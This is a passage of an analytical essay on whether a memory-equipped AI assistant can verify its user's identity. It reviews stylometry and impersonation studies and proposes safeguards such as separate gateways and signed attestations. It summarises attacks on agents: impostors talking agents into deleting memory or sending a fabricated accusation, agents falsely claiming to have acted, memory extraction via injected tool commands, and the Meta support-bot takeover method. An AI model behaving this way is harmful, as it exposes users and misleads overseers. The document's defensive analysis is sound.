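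As a toy example, suppose the software reduces Ana's writing to five yes-or-no features, such as whether she opens with a greeting and whether she uses more commas than most people, and gets 10110. It picks a secret digit at random, say 1, and repeats it five times to get 11111. It then stores 01001, which marks the places where the two strings differ. This string is called helper data and can be public. The next time, Ana is in a hurry and her writing gives 10010. The software flips the digits that the helper data marks, gets 11011, and takes the majority digit, which is 1. It recovers the secret digit as long as no more than two of the five features have changed. Many such groups of features would give a longer key.

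The helper data does leak some information, because anyone who sees 01001 can work out that Ana's original reading was either 10110 or its exact opposite. Someone who also knows that Ana opens with a greeting can tell which one it was. A fuzzy extractor is therefore secure only to the extent that its input is hard to predict for an attacker who knows everything that is public.

This is a serious problem for Wright's boldest claim, that the whole profile could be published without helping an attacker. He compares the profile to a public key in elliptic-curve cryptography and the user's live behaviour to the private key. But a public key is safe to publish because working out the private key from it would take an impossible amount of computation. An attacker can learn Ana's habits just by reading a description of them. For example, if the profile records that she opens with a greeting, anyone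 who reads it learns the first digit.

Wright argues that the profile cannot contain the responses because the challenges are new each time. However, the extractor needs nearly the same input every time. If Ana's reading changes with the question, so does the key, and she can't open her own vault. A reading that stays the same whatever the question must consist of her general habits, which the profile describes. Wright acknowledges that generating suitable challenges is the hard problem. He believes it can be solved but does not claim to have solved it.

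This objection applies less to an older system he describes, which asked people to draw a tree and measured the force, speed and hesitation of their hand movements. A thief could not easily reconstruct these from finished drawings. Similarly, a chat log records what Ana typed but not her typing rhythm. That rhythm might therefore be harder to steal than her style, although it would probably change on an unfamiliar hotel keyboard.

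### What 200 words reveal

Even without an imitator, recognising someone by wording alone is difficult. In *Speaker Verification in Agent-generated Conversations*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2024) asked untrained people and GPT-3.5 whether two sets of lines came from the same speaker. Many of the speakers were characters in films and sitcoms. Even when the lines from different speakers also came from different sources, such as Harry Potter and a sitcom, the people and GPT-3.5 were each right only about 57% of the time.

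Newer models do better. *SPARC* (Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts from more than 12,500 podcast speakers. In the main test, a program received about 200 words from one speaker and up to 20 reference utterances, and had to judge whether they came from the same person. The researchers tested five conventional ways of comparing texts and three language models: GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-9B. They told the language models to focus on style rather than topic and reply with a score from 0 to 100.

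When the samples came from different episodes, GPT-5-mini and Llama each had an equal error rate between 25% and 29%. Within a single episode, where the speakers share a subject, the rates rose to 32% for Llama and 35% for GPT-5-mini. The rate for SentenceBERT, one of the conventional methods, rose from 35% to 46%, close to guessing, apparently because it had been distinguishing subjects more than speakers.

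The lowest error rate, 25%, is also too optimistic. It comes from a collection of podcasts in which both samples came from the same series in 81% of the genuine pairs but in none of the impostor pairs, so a model could score well by recognising the show. When Tsaprazlis and colleagues used only pairs from different series, the error rates rose to 40% for GPT-5-mini and 39% for Llama.

One set of trials resembles an impersonation more closely. The genuine samples came from different episodes than the reference, while the impostor's sample came from the same one. Both models did worse than guessing, with error rates of 54% and 56%, presumably because the shared subject outweighed the style. In the same way, a thief who chats about Ana's flat in Porto would seem more like Ana than she does when she talks about something new.

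At an equal error rate of 25%, 75% of genuine users pass and 25% of impostors do, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3. The table shows what different results would mean for Ana's bank, starting again from odds of 4 to 1 that she is genuine.

| Test and model | Genuine users who pass | Impostors who pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Odds after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different episodes, GPT-5-mini | 74.7% | 25.3% | 3.0 | 12 to 1 |
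| Same episode, Llama | 67.8% | 32.2% | 2.1 | 8 to 1 |
| Different series, Llama | 60.9% | 39.1% | 1.6 | 6 to 1 |
| Strict setting, GPT-5-mini | 27.7% | 1% | 28 | 111 to 1 |
| Strict setting, Llama | 13.3% | 1% | 13 | 53 to 1 |

The last two rows come from trials with different episodes, in which the two models had nearly the same equal error rate (28.5% and 28.1%). At a threshold that let only 1% of impostors pass, GPT-5-mini accepted more than twice as many genuine speakers as Llama. A bank that compared only the equal error rates would miss this difference.

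Under the strict setting, an assistant could sensibly count a pass as fairly strong evidence and mostly ignore a failure. With GPT-5-mini, 72.3% of genuine users and 99% of impostors fail, so a failure only lowers the odds that the user is genuine from 4:1 to about 3:1. Ana would lose little by trying the style check, but about seven times in ten she would gain nothing from it.

Recognition at these rates is far too weak to protect Wright's vault. If one stranger in four produces the same key as Ana, the key is about as strong as a password with four possible values. An attacker who had stolen the encrypted vault and the helper data could try other people's writing until a sample opened the vault. At the strict setting this would take about a hundred attempts on average, but Ana herself would usually be locked out. A purpose-built system would no doubt beat a general model with a short prompt,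 but it would need to be many orders of magnitude better.

SPARC tests only part of what an assistant would do, and on somewhat different material. *HANSEN* (Tripto, Uchendu and colleagues, 2023) found that established authorship methods performed about as well on spoken as on written text. But typed chats also contain misspellings, capitals and emoji, which might make Ana easier to recognise than a podcaster. The models in SPARC are also smaller or older than the best now available. On the other hand, its impostors were ordinary strangers who weren't trying to sound like someone else.

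Wright expects recognition to get stronger as sessions accumulate. Tsaprazlis and colleagues found that the length of the new sample mattered more than the amount of reference material. Cutting the sample from 200 words to 50 raised GPT-5-mini's error rate from 28.5% to 35%, while cutting the reference material from 20 utterances to 5 raised it to 32.6%. They did not test anything close to three years of conversation, so a long history may still help. But Ana would have to write a lot before her assistant could compare it with her past writing, and a person locked out of her bank account tends to write short messages.

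### Recognition by what people say

Language models identify people much better when they can use the content of someone's writing as well as its style. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among about 89,000 candidates on Hacker News, a technology forum. A model first summarised each account's posts as a biographical profile. Software then found the hundred candidates most similar to each LinkedIn profile, one model chose the most likely match, and a stronger model checked that choice and gave a confidence level.

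At a threshold where 99% of the proposed matches were correct, the system found 45.1% of the people. An older method that compared lists of attributes, such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1%. The people in the test had publicly linked their accounts before the researchers removed the links, so they were probably easier to find than someone trying to hide.

An assistant could recognise Ana in the same way, from her job, the cities she mentions and her opinions of films. But a thief who has read her memory store can mention these facts too. The result also suggests that the provider may not be the only one who can build a detailed profile of her. In a related experiment, an AI agent searched the open web for the person behind an account, at a cost of $1 to $4 per attempt. A stranger could use the same methods to gather Ana's scattered posts and give them to a model that imitates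 her.

### Imitating a particular person

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, came closest to repeating Wright's test with real impostors. In their Personal Imitation Game, three people who know one another chat by text for up to ten minutes about a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. One asks questions, one behaves naturally, and the third imitates the second. The questioners identified the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, a result that could be due to chance. When they chose wrongly, they were still 72% confident on average.

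The players could not ask personal questions unrelated to the topic, so the rules would probably have excluded what Wright asked Elena. Friends might do better if they could ask anything. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that people can reliably recognise a friend from how they converse, and Wright's confidence about Elena isn't much evidence that they can.

The researchers then built an imitator of their lead author. It could search 434,085 messages from about ten years of his conversations, and it had his scores on a personality test, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. This is very close to the profile that Wright would be willing to publish. The system ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, already an old model. Friends and colleagues took it for the author in 7 of 10 rounds against a human imitator. When it was up against the author himself, they correctly identified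 him in 13 of 20 rounds. With only 20 rounds, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%.

Knowing someone well probably makes it easier to recognise their writing. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), seven acquaintances of one person chose that person's real replies more often than those of any simulation, but five strangers did not. Twelve judges are too few to show how much familiarity helps.

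In *IMPersona*, a larger experiment by Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), 114 participants held three-minute chats with people they knew or with imitations of them, and the imitations sometimes fooled even relatives. The best imitator was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, fine-tuned on message histories and connected to a store of memories. Participants took it for the real person in 44% of chats, compared with 25% for the best model that worked from a prompt and examples. They recognised the real person as human in 71%. A favourable verdict was therefore only about 1.6 times as likely for the real person as for the best imitator (a likelihood ratio of 0.71 ÷ 0.44).

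Shi and colleagues put the computing cost at less than $5. A version trained on only 500 examples did about as well as the best prompted model, and three years of Ana's chats would contain far more than that. The thief who has copied her memory store can already pass a quiz, and he also has what he needs to train an imitator.

Software is harder to fool than people, at least with simple methods. Like forensic linguists, it detects patterns that most readers miss. Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie during a cruise around the world, wrote to her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons and copied the habit, but linguists could tell that he used them in different grammatical positions.

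Zeng and Nini (2026) tell this story as background to a test of AI imitation in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*. In the test, reported in March 2026, they gave GPT-4o samples of a person's writing and asked it to rewrite someone else's text in that style. The samples came from 76 people who wrote Enron e-mails, 46 who wrote text messages and chats, and 60 Twitter users. The four kinds of prompt ranged from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and voted on them. The researchers then ran six authorship checks on the results.

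One of the checks, LambdaG, compares probabilities as Gwern's personal model would, but it uses models of each author's grammar. The researchers converted every check's scores into logarithms of likelihood ratios, so a negative score means the text more probably came from somebody else. The great majority of results were negative, and elaborate prompts worked no better than simple ones. AdHominem, a neural network, was the weakest check, with many scores close to zero.

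Some checks rejected the imitations more reliably than writing by other people. On the Enron e-mails, the rejection rate of one neural method, LUAR, was 69% higher for imitations than for other people's writing. Zeng and Nini suggest that the AI's text was easier to detect because it was too varied. People repeat their favourite words and constructions, while GPT-4o used a wider vocabulary than the people it was imitating. The neural methods may therefore have been detecting AI as much as recognising authors.

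GPT-4o was an old model by then. Zeng and Nini also did not fine-tune a model on one author, let an attacker adjust his text in response to a checker's scores, or ask people to judge the results. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, November 2026) filled one of these gaps by testing newer models. Gupta and Ishihara chose 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles. They gave six models three reviews by each reviewer, about 2,100 words in all, and had each model write a new review of a different type of product.

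Gemini 3 Pro's reviews passed as the author's in 32.5% of cases. None of the other five models, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, exceeded 3%. But Gemini copied heavily from the samples, even when told not to. Its reviews contained about 700 exact sentence matches with the samples under each type of prompt, compared with 58 between different reviews by the same people. A checker could look for sentences copied from Ana's past messages, though an attacker who expected this could rephrase them.

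More determined attacks have done better. Gupta and Ishihara cite 2025 work by Alperin and colleagues, who used open models strategically against authorship checks and succeeded in up to 78% of impersonation attempts. So the failure of simple prompts is reassuring only about an opportunist who finds Ana's phone and asks a chatbot to write like her, not about someone who fine-tunes a model and tests each draft against his own checker. He could build that checker from the profile that Wright would publish.

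Gupta and Ishihara also found that the writers with the most consistent style were the easiest to imitate, and that an unusual style did not reliably protect against imitation. This complicates vouching, because consistency also lets an assistant recognise its user. If Ana writes much the same way every day, both she and an imitator should find the test easier to pass.

### Guessing age from behaviour

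The most similar system in wide use has the much simpler task of predicting whether the user is an adult. OpenAI began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. It uses the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. An adult whom the system wrongly treats as a minor can appeal by taking a selfie for Persona, an outside company that checks ages.

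Habits of use may help more here than wording. In SPARC, programs also had to judge whether two speakers belonged to the same age group (under 30, 30 to 60, or over 60). None had an equal error rate below 44% in the main tests. Inaccurate age labels may explain part of this failure, because the researchers estimated the speakers' ages with software, and in a small sample those estimates agreed with the majority of human listeners only 64% of the time.

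Age prediction can tolerate errors because a misjudged adult can regain the features she lost by taking a selfie, a check that doesn't depend on her behaviour. Ana's bank would be relying on her assistant because the bank's usual checks were unavailable. If she could take a selfie that the bank trusted, she would hardly need the assistant to vouch for her.

She would also be departing from her usual habits. The assistant may know that she writes from Lisbon on weekday evenings, but she is now writing from a hotel abroad at three in the morning, which would look less normal than a thief using her phone at home.

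### When the user changes

People also change slowly, and an assistant that has known someone for years has to allow for that. The closest evidence comes from Lermen and colleagues, who split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users into two parts a year apart and tried to match the parts among 10,000 candidates. At 99% precision, their system recognised a third of the users and missed the rest. It had hundreds of comments per person and could use interests and biographical details as well as style. Many people evidently remain recognisable after a year, but for most of these users it was a year of ordinary life.

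Grief is a harder case. Suppose Ana's father dies, and for two months she writes short, flat messages in the middle of the night. Players in the Personal Imitation Game often recognised their friends by signs of sociability and conscientiousness, and bereavement can suppress both. A stroke, a new drug or early dementia could also change her vocabulary and grammar. An assistant might notice the change and kindly ask her about it, but when it has to vouch for her, it can't easily tell a changed Ana from somebody else. A bank therefore shouldn't treat the assistant's doubts as evidence of fraud.

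If Ana broke her wrist and began dictating, an assistant that had only her typed messages for comparison might mistake her for someone else. Tripto and colleagues compared writing and speech by the same people and found that the speech had shorter sentences, more repetition and more use of "I" and "you". Keeping separate references for typed and spoken text would fix this problem fairly easily.

If Ana does move to Porto and starts writing in Portuguese, much of her reference material becomes useless. A method that counts English function words, such as "of" and "but", won't work on her Portuguese messages. Some habits may carry over, such as how she greets people or how directly she asks for things, but learners write simpler sentences that resemble those of other learners, which makes her harder to recognise. The assistant would have to build up a new reference, and for some months it would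 have little basis for judging who is typing.

The most common change is probably that people let an AI write for them. If Ana asks her assistant to polish a message before she sends it to the bank, an authorship check may reject it for the same reason that Zeng and Nini's checks rejected imitations, even though she meant every word. Accepting an impostor is a worse error, and it becomes more likely if the memory store files the assistant's drafts as Ana's own writing, because her reference gradually becomes a sample of the model's style. Gupta and Ishihara found that simple word counts could distinguish human reviews and those of the six models with 87% accuracy, so each model has a recognisable style. Anyone who drafted messages with the same model would then look a little like Ana. The assistant should learn her style only from text she typed herself, and ask her to type without help when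 it tests her.

A reference that never changes will eventually shut Ana out. With Wright's fuzzy extractor this would happen abruptly, because once her habits had moved beyond the tolerance, the extractor would no longer produce the key and the vault would stay closed. A reference that adapts to her can let in the wrong person, because it will also adapt to a partner or thief who uses her account for long enough. The safest compromise may be to update the reference only from sessions that Ana began with a strong login, such as a security key. That stops a thief who has only her password from changing the reference, but not a partner who uses her laptop after she has logged in.

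## Keeping impostors from persuading the assistant

The assistant has to use the number of right quiz answers and the style-check score to decide whether the person typing is Ana. Leaving this decision to the language model is risky because the model decides from text, much of which an impostor would have written. The advantage is that the model ran the tests and can make allowances if Ana has a concussion or is using a foreign keyboard.

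The model receives the provider's instructions, the retrieved memories and everything the visitor has typed as one long passage. Developers train models to give the instructions more weight, but a persistent visitor can sometimes overcome this tendency. An impostor who doesn't know which street the flat was on can say he has had an accident or that his flight leaves in an hour. Ana might truthfully say the same things, and a model that makes allowances for her will also make them for him.

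Even occasional successful persuasion makes a pass much weaker evidence of identity. In the earlier example of five questions with a pass mark of four, Ana was 137 times more likely to pass than a stranger. Suppose that a stranger who fails can still talk the model into passing him one time in six. He then passes about 17% of the time instead of 0.7%, and the likelihood ratio drops to about 5. The bank's odds that Ana is genuine start at 4 to 1, and a pass now raises them to 21 to 1 instead of 550 to 1. The one-in-six figure is invented, but some of the agents described below did worse.

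### A test that the model sets and marks itself

In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, published in September 2026, Abbas and Xu staged much the same conversation with five models. The user first claimed to have helped develop the model, and none accepted the claim. The user then asked each model to verify it by asking its own questions. When a model agreed, the user gave answers that the researchers had prepared elsewhere from public information and general engineering knowledge. The table shows how the conversations ended.

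| Model | When asked for a test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Refused, because it could not check the answers | Cannot verify |
| ChatGPT | Tested the user's knowledge, but said that knowledge does not prove identity | Cannot verify |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Wrote and marked a developer test | Verified |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Wrote and marked a developer test | Verified |
| Llama 3.2 | Wrote and marked a developer test | Accepted the user as its developer |

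Mistral's questions covered an undisclosed dataset and private details of its deployment. It had no record of the right answers, so it could judge only whether the replies sounded like a developer's. The test was circular because the model both wrote the questions and marked the replies using its own idea of what a developer would know. A real developer would presumably pass, but so would anyone who can write convincing technical prose, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Abbas and Xu point out that harder questions wouldn't help, because nothing ties an answer to a particular person.

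The false verdicts did not change what the user was allowed to do. Qwen and Mistral both said that his new status gave him no extra access. Llama claimed that it could see hidden settings of its own system, some of which didn't fit the Windows computer it was running on, but it refused to hand over server names, keys or passwords. This is only mildly reassuring, because the researchers asked Qwen and Mistral whether access had changed and took their answers as the result, and none of the models had tools that could do any harm. The researchers worry most that an application could save "verified developer" to the model's memory and a later session could treat it as established fact.

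The paper reports one outcome per model, which is too few to rank them. The person also claimed to be a developer, and none of the models had any memory of that person. The experiment therefore tests how models handle an identity claim they cannot check, whereas Ana's assistant has some ways to check.

### Whether memory breaks the circle

If the assistant asks Ana about the flat, the right answer is in a message from two years ago, so it doesn't depend on the model's guess about what Ana would know. As long as the software checks the reply against that message, a stranger can't pass just by sounding plausible.

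To treat the record as evidence about the visitor, however, the assistant has to assume that Ana wrote it and that nobody else has read it. It cannot establish either by consulting the record, which would look exactly the same if a thief had copied it the day before. A rich memory therefore moves the circularity from the answers to the custody of the store. Only something outside the conversation can help with custody, such as a log of which sessions began with a strong login. (It matters who can write to the store as well, since false entries in an agent's profile of its owner can change whom it trusts, as *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) describes.)

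A shared past also gives an impostor more material for persuading the assistant. In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) studied AI agents that mislead other agents. When the misleading agent invoked a limited earlier agreement, the rate of unauthorised requests rose from 43.3% to 96.7%, although nobody's permissions had changed. Unlike an assistant without a memory, Ana's has past arrangements that an impostor could exploit. Someone who had read her chats could cite a real one and claim that it covers the present request.

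### Agents that took a stranger for their owner

Researchers have already fooled agents that had memories and knew who their owner was. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of AI agents misbehave. The agents had e-mail accounts, long-term memory files and control of their own computers. One of them, Ash, took instructions from its owner, Chris, on the chat platform Discord.

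A researcher changed his display name to "Chris" in a channel where he had already been asking Ash for other people's information. Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID number had not changed and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or its earlier suspicions. This time Ash accepted the name and tone as sufficient proof of identity and followed his instructions to delete its memory files, change its name and reassign administrative access. In a later test, a researcher used the same disguise to get Ash to send its whole mailing list a fabricated accusation against a named person.

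Ash's memory files didn't protect it, but nobody had designed it to recognise Chris from what it remembered, and it didn't ask the impostor anything. The incident is therefore little evidence of how well a quiz or a style check would have worked. It does show that an agent may skip a check it can make, since Ash had compared ID numbers in the first channel and could have done so again. Several researchers had tried to pose as the owner and failed before one of them succeeded this way, and an attacker could also keep trying until something worked.

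Models vary a good deal in this respect. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) rebuilt the incident and ran it on six models, only one of which attempted the forbidden action. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev et al., 2026) tested 14 models as customer support agents that could issue refunds and change e-mail addresses. Callers claimed to be important customers in a hurry, or to have a manager's permission. The agents broke the security rules in 4.0% of trials when they worked through the case alone, and in 16.9% when a simulated customer talked to them. The figures come from only three tasks, one of which involved a genuine customer, so 16.9% is not quite a false acceptance rate.

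The most extensive test, *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), used personal agents with access to payment apps, passwords and private messages. An attacker posed as someone the user trusted and tried to get money or credentials out of the agent over a long chat. On the Chinese tasks, the attack success rate ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The agents checked fewer than a third of the claims that called for checking, even when they had the tools to do so. None of the impostors claimed to be the user, so the results show how easily a false story can persuade an agent, but not how often an agent would mistake a thief for Ana.

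Adding a warning to GPT-5.4's instructions reduced how often it gave in to one kind of attack from 18.1% to 0.6%. But when the attacker also included commands aimed at the model in his messages, it gave in 45.0% of the time despite the warning. A provider that used only a warning would be relying on attackers not to include such commands.

He and colleagues also counted how often agents falsely claimed to have done something, such as calling the police. GPT-6 did this 54 times on the Chinese tasks and Gemini 3.1 did it 287 times. If Ana's assistant told the bank that it had checked her login, the bank could not safely assume that it had done so.

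### The Meta account takeovers

In 2026, attackers used an AI support tool from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to take over real accounts on a large scale. The tool could let locked-out customers back in, as Ana wants her bank to do, but it was a customer support bot, not a personal assistant with years of memories of one person, and it did not vouch for anyone to a third party.

Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) introduced the assistant that December. When Meta (2026) launched it widely in March, the assistant could reset passwords and change profile settings on Facebook, with Instagram to follow. Meta had also begun offering it to people who could not log in to either service, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada. On its product page, *Customer support*, Meta promised "Solutions, not just suggestions".

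By the end of May, instructions for abusing the assistant were circulating on the messaging service Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) described the method from a video that hackers had posted there. The attacker used a VPN, which disguises a computer's location, to appear to be near the account owner's home. He asked for a password reset, chose to chat with the assistant, and told it to link the account to his own e-mail address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, which let him set a new password without ever having to show that the account was his.

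Hackers posted pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. They also took accounts with short names, which collectors value, and SecurityWeek reported that many high-profile accounts were sold on the dark web.

Meta had to notify American states of the breach. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. It dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, so the attacks may have gone on for six weeks before Meta noticed. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Telegram messages suggesting an even longer period. The total is probably too high. Meta counted accounts where somebody had reset the password through the tool, two-factor login was off and an outsider had probably got in, but it acknowledged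 that the real owners may have done some of the resets.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, says that the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but that a fault in separate code kept the system from checking whether the e-mail address supplied was the one on the account. On the day it discovered the attacks, Meta switched the tool off and cancelled the reset links that the faulty code had produced. It then made the owners of affected accounts authenticate again and choose new passwords. It planned to notify them and recommend two-factor login, and it promised to fix the check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems.

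Press reports presented this as a story about a gullible chatbot, while Meta blamed the code around it. Both can be true, since the assistant passed on the attacker's request and the program that should have blocked it did not. The attacker hardly had to persuade the assistant. A model that rejected more suspicious requests might have stopped some of the attackers, but code that correctly compared two e-mail addresses would have stopped them all, however they phrased the request. According to both Meta and the hackers, accounts were safe if they had two-factor login, which also does not depend on the chatbot's judgment.

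### Taking the decision away from the model

The remedy is to treat the model's assessment as advice and have an ordinary program make the decision. Kodathala's aiAuthZ, for example, is a gateway that runs on a separate computer, out of the AI agent's reach, and approves or blocks each action the agent tries to take.

Each user has a secret key, which the gateway also knows. The user's software attaches a code to every message, calculated from the key, the user and session, the message, the time and a single-use random number. The gateway recalculates the code to confirm who sent the message. By default, it rejects messages whose time is more than five minutes off, and it rejects any repeated random number, so an eavesdropper cannot resend an old message. The first verified message ties the session to one user. When the agent tries to act, the gateway looks up what that user may do. A sender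 can claim anything in a message, including that the owner has approved, but that does not change whose session it is.

Kodathala tried eight attacks on 15 models. Among the models that completed all eight, one refused every attack and the worst refused only 38%. With the gateway in place, no forbidden action went through with any model, as one would expect from a program that forbids those actions to anyone but the owner. A second comparison, using nine incidents adapted from *Agents of Chaos*, is more relevant to identity. The full gateway blocked all nine, while a version that checked the requested action but not the person blocked four. An impostor often asks for something the owner is allowed to do, and a rule that considers only the action can't tell the two people apart.

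The gateway gave no protection when agents kept their own built-in tools alongside it, because they used only those tools. Its rules also blocked a legitimate payment in a set of banking tasks because the recipient was new, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%.

For Ana's assistant, the same separation could work like this.

1. A login program checks her password or security key and opens a session. The model can see whose session it is but cannot change it.
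2. The model asks its questions, compares her writing with earlier samples, and returns a score with reasons. For example, it might report four correct answers out of five, in the second round, with too little text to judge style.
3. A separate program counts the rounds and applies rules that the provider fixed in advance, using the model's score and the login record.
4. If the result meets the rules, this program signs the attestation with a key that the model cannot use. The attestation lists the checks that Ana passed and comes from the program's own records, so it doesn't matter if the model claims to have checked something that it hasn't.
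5. A request to change her e-mail address or password goes to the login program, which applies its own rules whatever she has said in the chat.

The signature in step 4 must be a public-key signature, which a bank can check but not produce. Kodathala's codes would not work here because both sides hold the same secret, so anyone who can check a code can also forge one.

A visitor can still influence the score in step 2 by persuading the model. The provider can reduce this risk by marking each answer in a fresh conversation, where the model is given only the question, the reference answer and the reply, and by adding up the marks in ordinary code. A plea about a missed flight then won't reach the marking model unless the visitor puts it in his answer. Some pleas will still get through, so the rules should also limit what a good score alone allows.

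This works well if Ana has lost only her second factor, because her password then serves the same purpose as the PIN in Brainard and colleagues' system. If an impostor has a 1% chance of knowing the password and a one-in-six chance of persuading the model, and the two are independent, he gets in about once in 600 attempts. An impostor who found the password in her notes would get in about once in six.

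### What this costs Ana when she has no key

Ana is at the hotel computer without her phone or codes, and she can't remember her password, so the login program has nothing to check. Under the strictest version of the design, the program will not sign even if the assistant gives her the highest possible score, so the false rejection rate for people in her position is 100%. Kodathala's gateway doesn't solve this problem, because it is built for users who already have a key.

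Another case in *Agents of Chaos* shows how this could affect an owner who is locked out. A researcher e-mailed two agents, falsely claiming to be their owner, Andy, and saying that a thief had taken over Andy's e-mail and Discord accounts. Both agents correctly refused to help. But they confirmed their decision by asking the Discord account that the thief had supposedly stolen, and each treated the other's agreement as further evidence. They also turned down the researcher's offers to send a photograph or answer personal questions. Shapira and colleagues note that an owner who was really locked out would have no way to regain the agents' trust. Ana's assistant could make the same mistake by sending a request for confirmation to her phone while the thief has it.

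A provider can soften the rule without giving the decision back to the model. A good score could be enough for a request that would do little harm if it came from an impostor, such as freezing Ana's bank card. A thief has no use for a frozen card, although a vindictive former partner might freeze it to cause trouble. For riskier requests, a good score could start a slower procedure in which a staff member reviews the case and the provider writes to every address on file, giving the real owner a few days to object. This requires staff whom people can reach. In 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, users who had lost their Instagram accounts said they could not reach a human.

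Ana could also leave a spare security key with her sister or put a printed recovery code in her suitcase before she travels, so that the login program has something to check. If she has done neither, the safest procedure may take several days, but she has to pay for the hotel tomorrow.

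## Protecting the memory from theft and false entries

A login program and a separate signing key protect the vouching step but not the memory store, which somebody could copy or alter months earlier. Even if Ana's assistant never vouches for her, a thief who copies the store gets her secrets, such as her father's diagnosis and her plans to change jobs. If her bank lets the assistant vouch for her, the thief also gets the answers to the quiz and enough text to train an imitator, so the copy may be worth as much to him as the money in her account.

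Ana can change a stolen password within a minute, but she can't change the past events a thief learns about from her assistant's memory. She may not learn of the theft, because copying leaves the original in place. If the provider discovers it, the assistant can limit its questions to what she has told it since the theft. The quiz would then become reliable again over some months, as long as the thief no longer had access. The stolen messages would still match her writing style, and her secrets would remain exposed.

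A few thefts also weaken the test for everyone else, because the bank can't tell which impostors have a copy of their victim's store. In the earlier five-question example, the likelihood ratio of a pass was 137 against a stranger and 1 against a thief with a copy. The overall ratio falls to 58 if one impostor in a hundred has a copy, and to 9 if one in ten does.

### How memories leak

The simplest way to steal from an agent's memory is to ask the agent for its contents. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested this on two agents with 200 stored requests each. One helped clinicians search health records, and the other shopped online. Thirty attacking prompts extracted 50 requests from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent. Each prompt specifically asked for the earlier requests and told the agent to output them in a way that suited its normal work, such as typing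 them into the shop's search box. Without the output instructions, the prompts extracted only 6 requests from the shopping agent. A larger memory leaked more requests in total but a smaller share of them. The health agent leaked 31 requests when it stored 50, and 59 when it stored 500.

In that experiment, the attacker and the victims shared one memory. Consumer assistants tie each memory store to one account, and Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) accept in *Isolated but Exposed* that this stops a stranger from using his own account to extract Ana's memories. Vouching could undo that protection if the assistant has to open Ana's store before she has logged in.

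Assistants also disclose memories without an attack. In *PrivacyBench* (2025), personal assistants revealed a user's secrets in 16.3% of conversations, and in 5.4% when they were instructed to protect privacy. But the search software still fetched secrets inappropriately more than 63% of the time, so protecting them depended entirely on the model leaving them out of its replies.

*FORGETMENOT* (2026), a November audit of commercial assistants, had Gemini send e-mails for its user. Over repeated trials, Gemini put 71% of the personal details in its memory into at least one e-mail, although nobody had mentioned them in those conversations. They included a home address, a miscarriage and a mother's maiden name. The overall leakage rate was lower, at 31.9%, and Gemini mostly protected identifiers.

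*Loose Lips* (2026) found that assistants revealed more of their users' private information the longer they talked to another agent. So if Ana's bank uses an agent to ask about her, her assistant should send it one fixed form and decline to chat.

Other attacks place commands, which the model can obey, in material the assistant reads, such as a web page, a document or a reply from an outside service. Gao and colleagues tested this with a malicious tool. A tool is an outside service that the assistant calls for something like a weather forecast, and assistants often include remembered details in these calls. The malicious tool's first reply contained a command to pass on whatever the assistant retrieved from memory. Later replies only named topics, such as health or money, so that the assistant would retrieve a different part of its memory each time.

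Agents usually stop after 5 to 20 tool calls per request, so the attack also left a note in memory that restarted it later. It extracted 80% of the records from simulated agents running on GPT-5-mini when the attacker could trigger it without limit, and 47% when users' requests triggered it only 20 times. Malicious add-ons are apparently common. *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, quotes security researchers who found malicious instructions in roughly 15% of the agent skills they had seen.

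A thief with a stolen session needs less ingenuity, because the provider's software treats him as Ana and he can simply ask for everything. He might have her unlocked phone, or he might have used malware to copy the file that keeps her browser logged in. A ready-made prompt for this already exists. In March 2026, Google launched a tool for moving memories from other assistants into Gemini. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes the launch demonstration, in which the user copies a prompt into the old assistant and pastes the resulting "User Onboarding Memory Log" into Gemini. A thief could use the same prompt and keep the log.

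*From Assistant to Double Agent* (2026) reports the closest experiment to a stolen session. It tested OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, with 40 cases per task. Attackers extracted a marked item from long-term memory in 54% to 62.5% of cases, depending on the model. They also changed such an item in 60.4% to 71.5% of cases by putting commands in the user's input. The best defence tested reduced these rates to between 15% and 20%. The three models were small or old. A thief with a real session could often succeed with an ordinary request.

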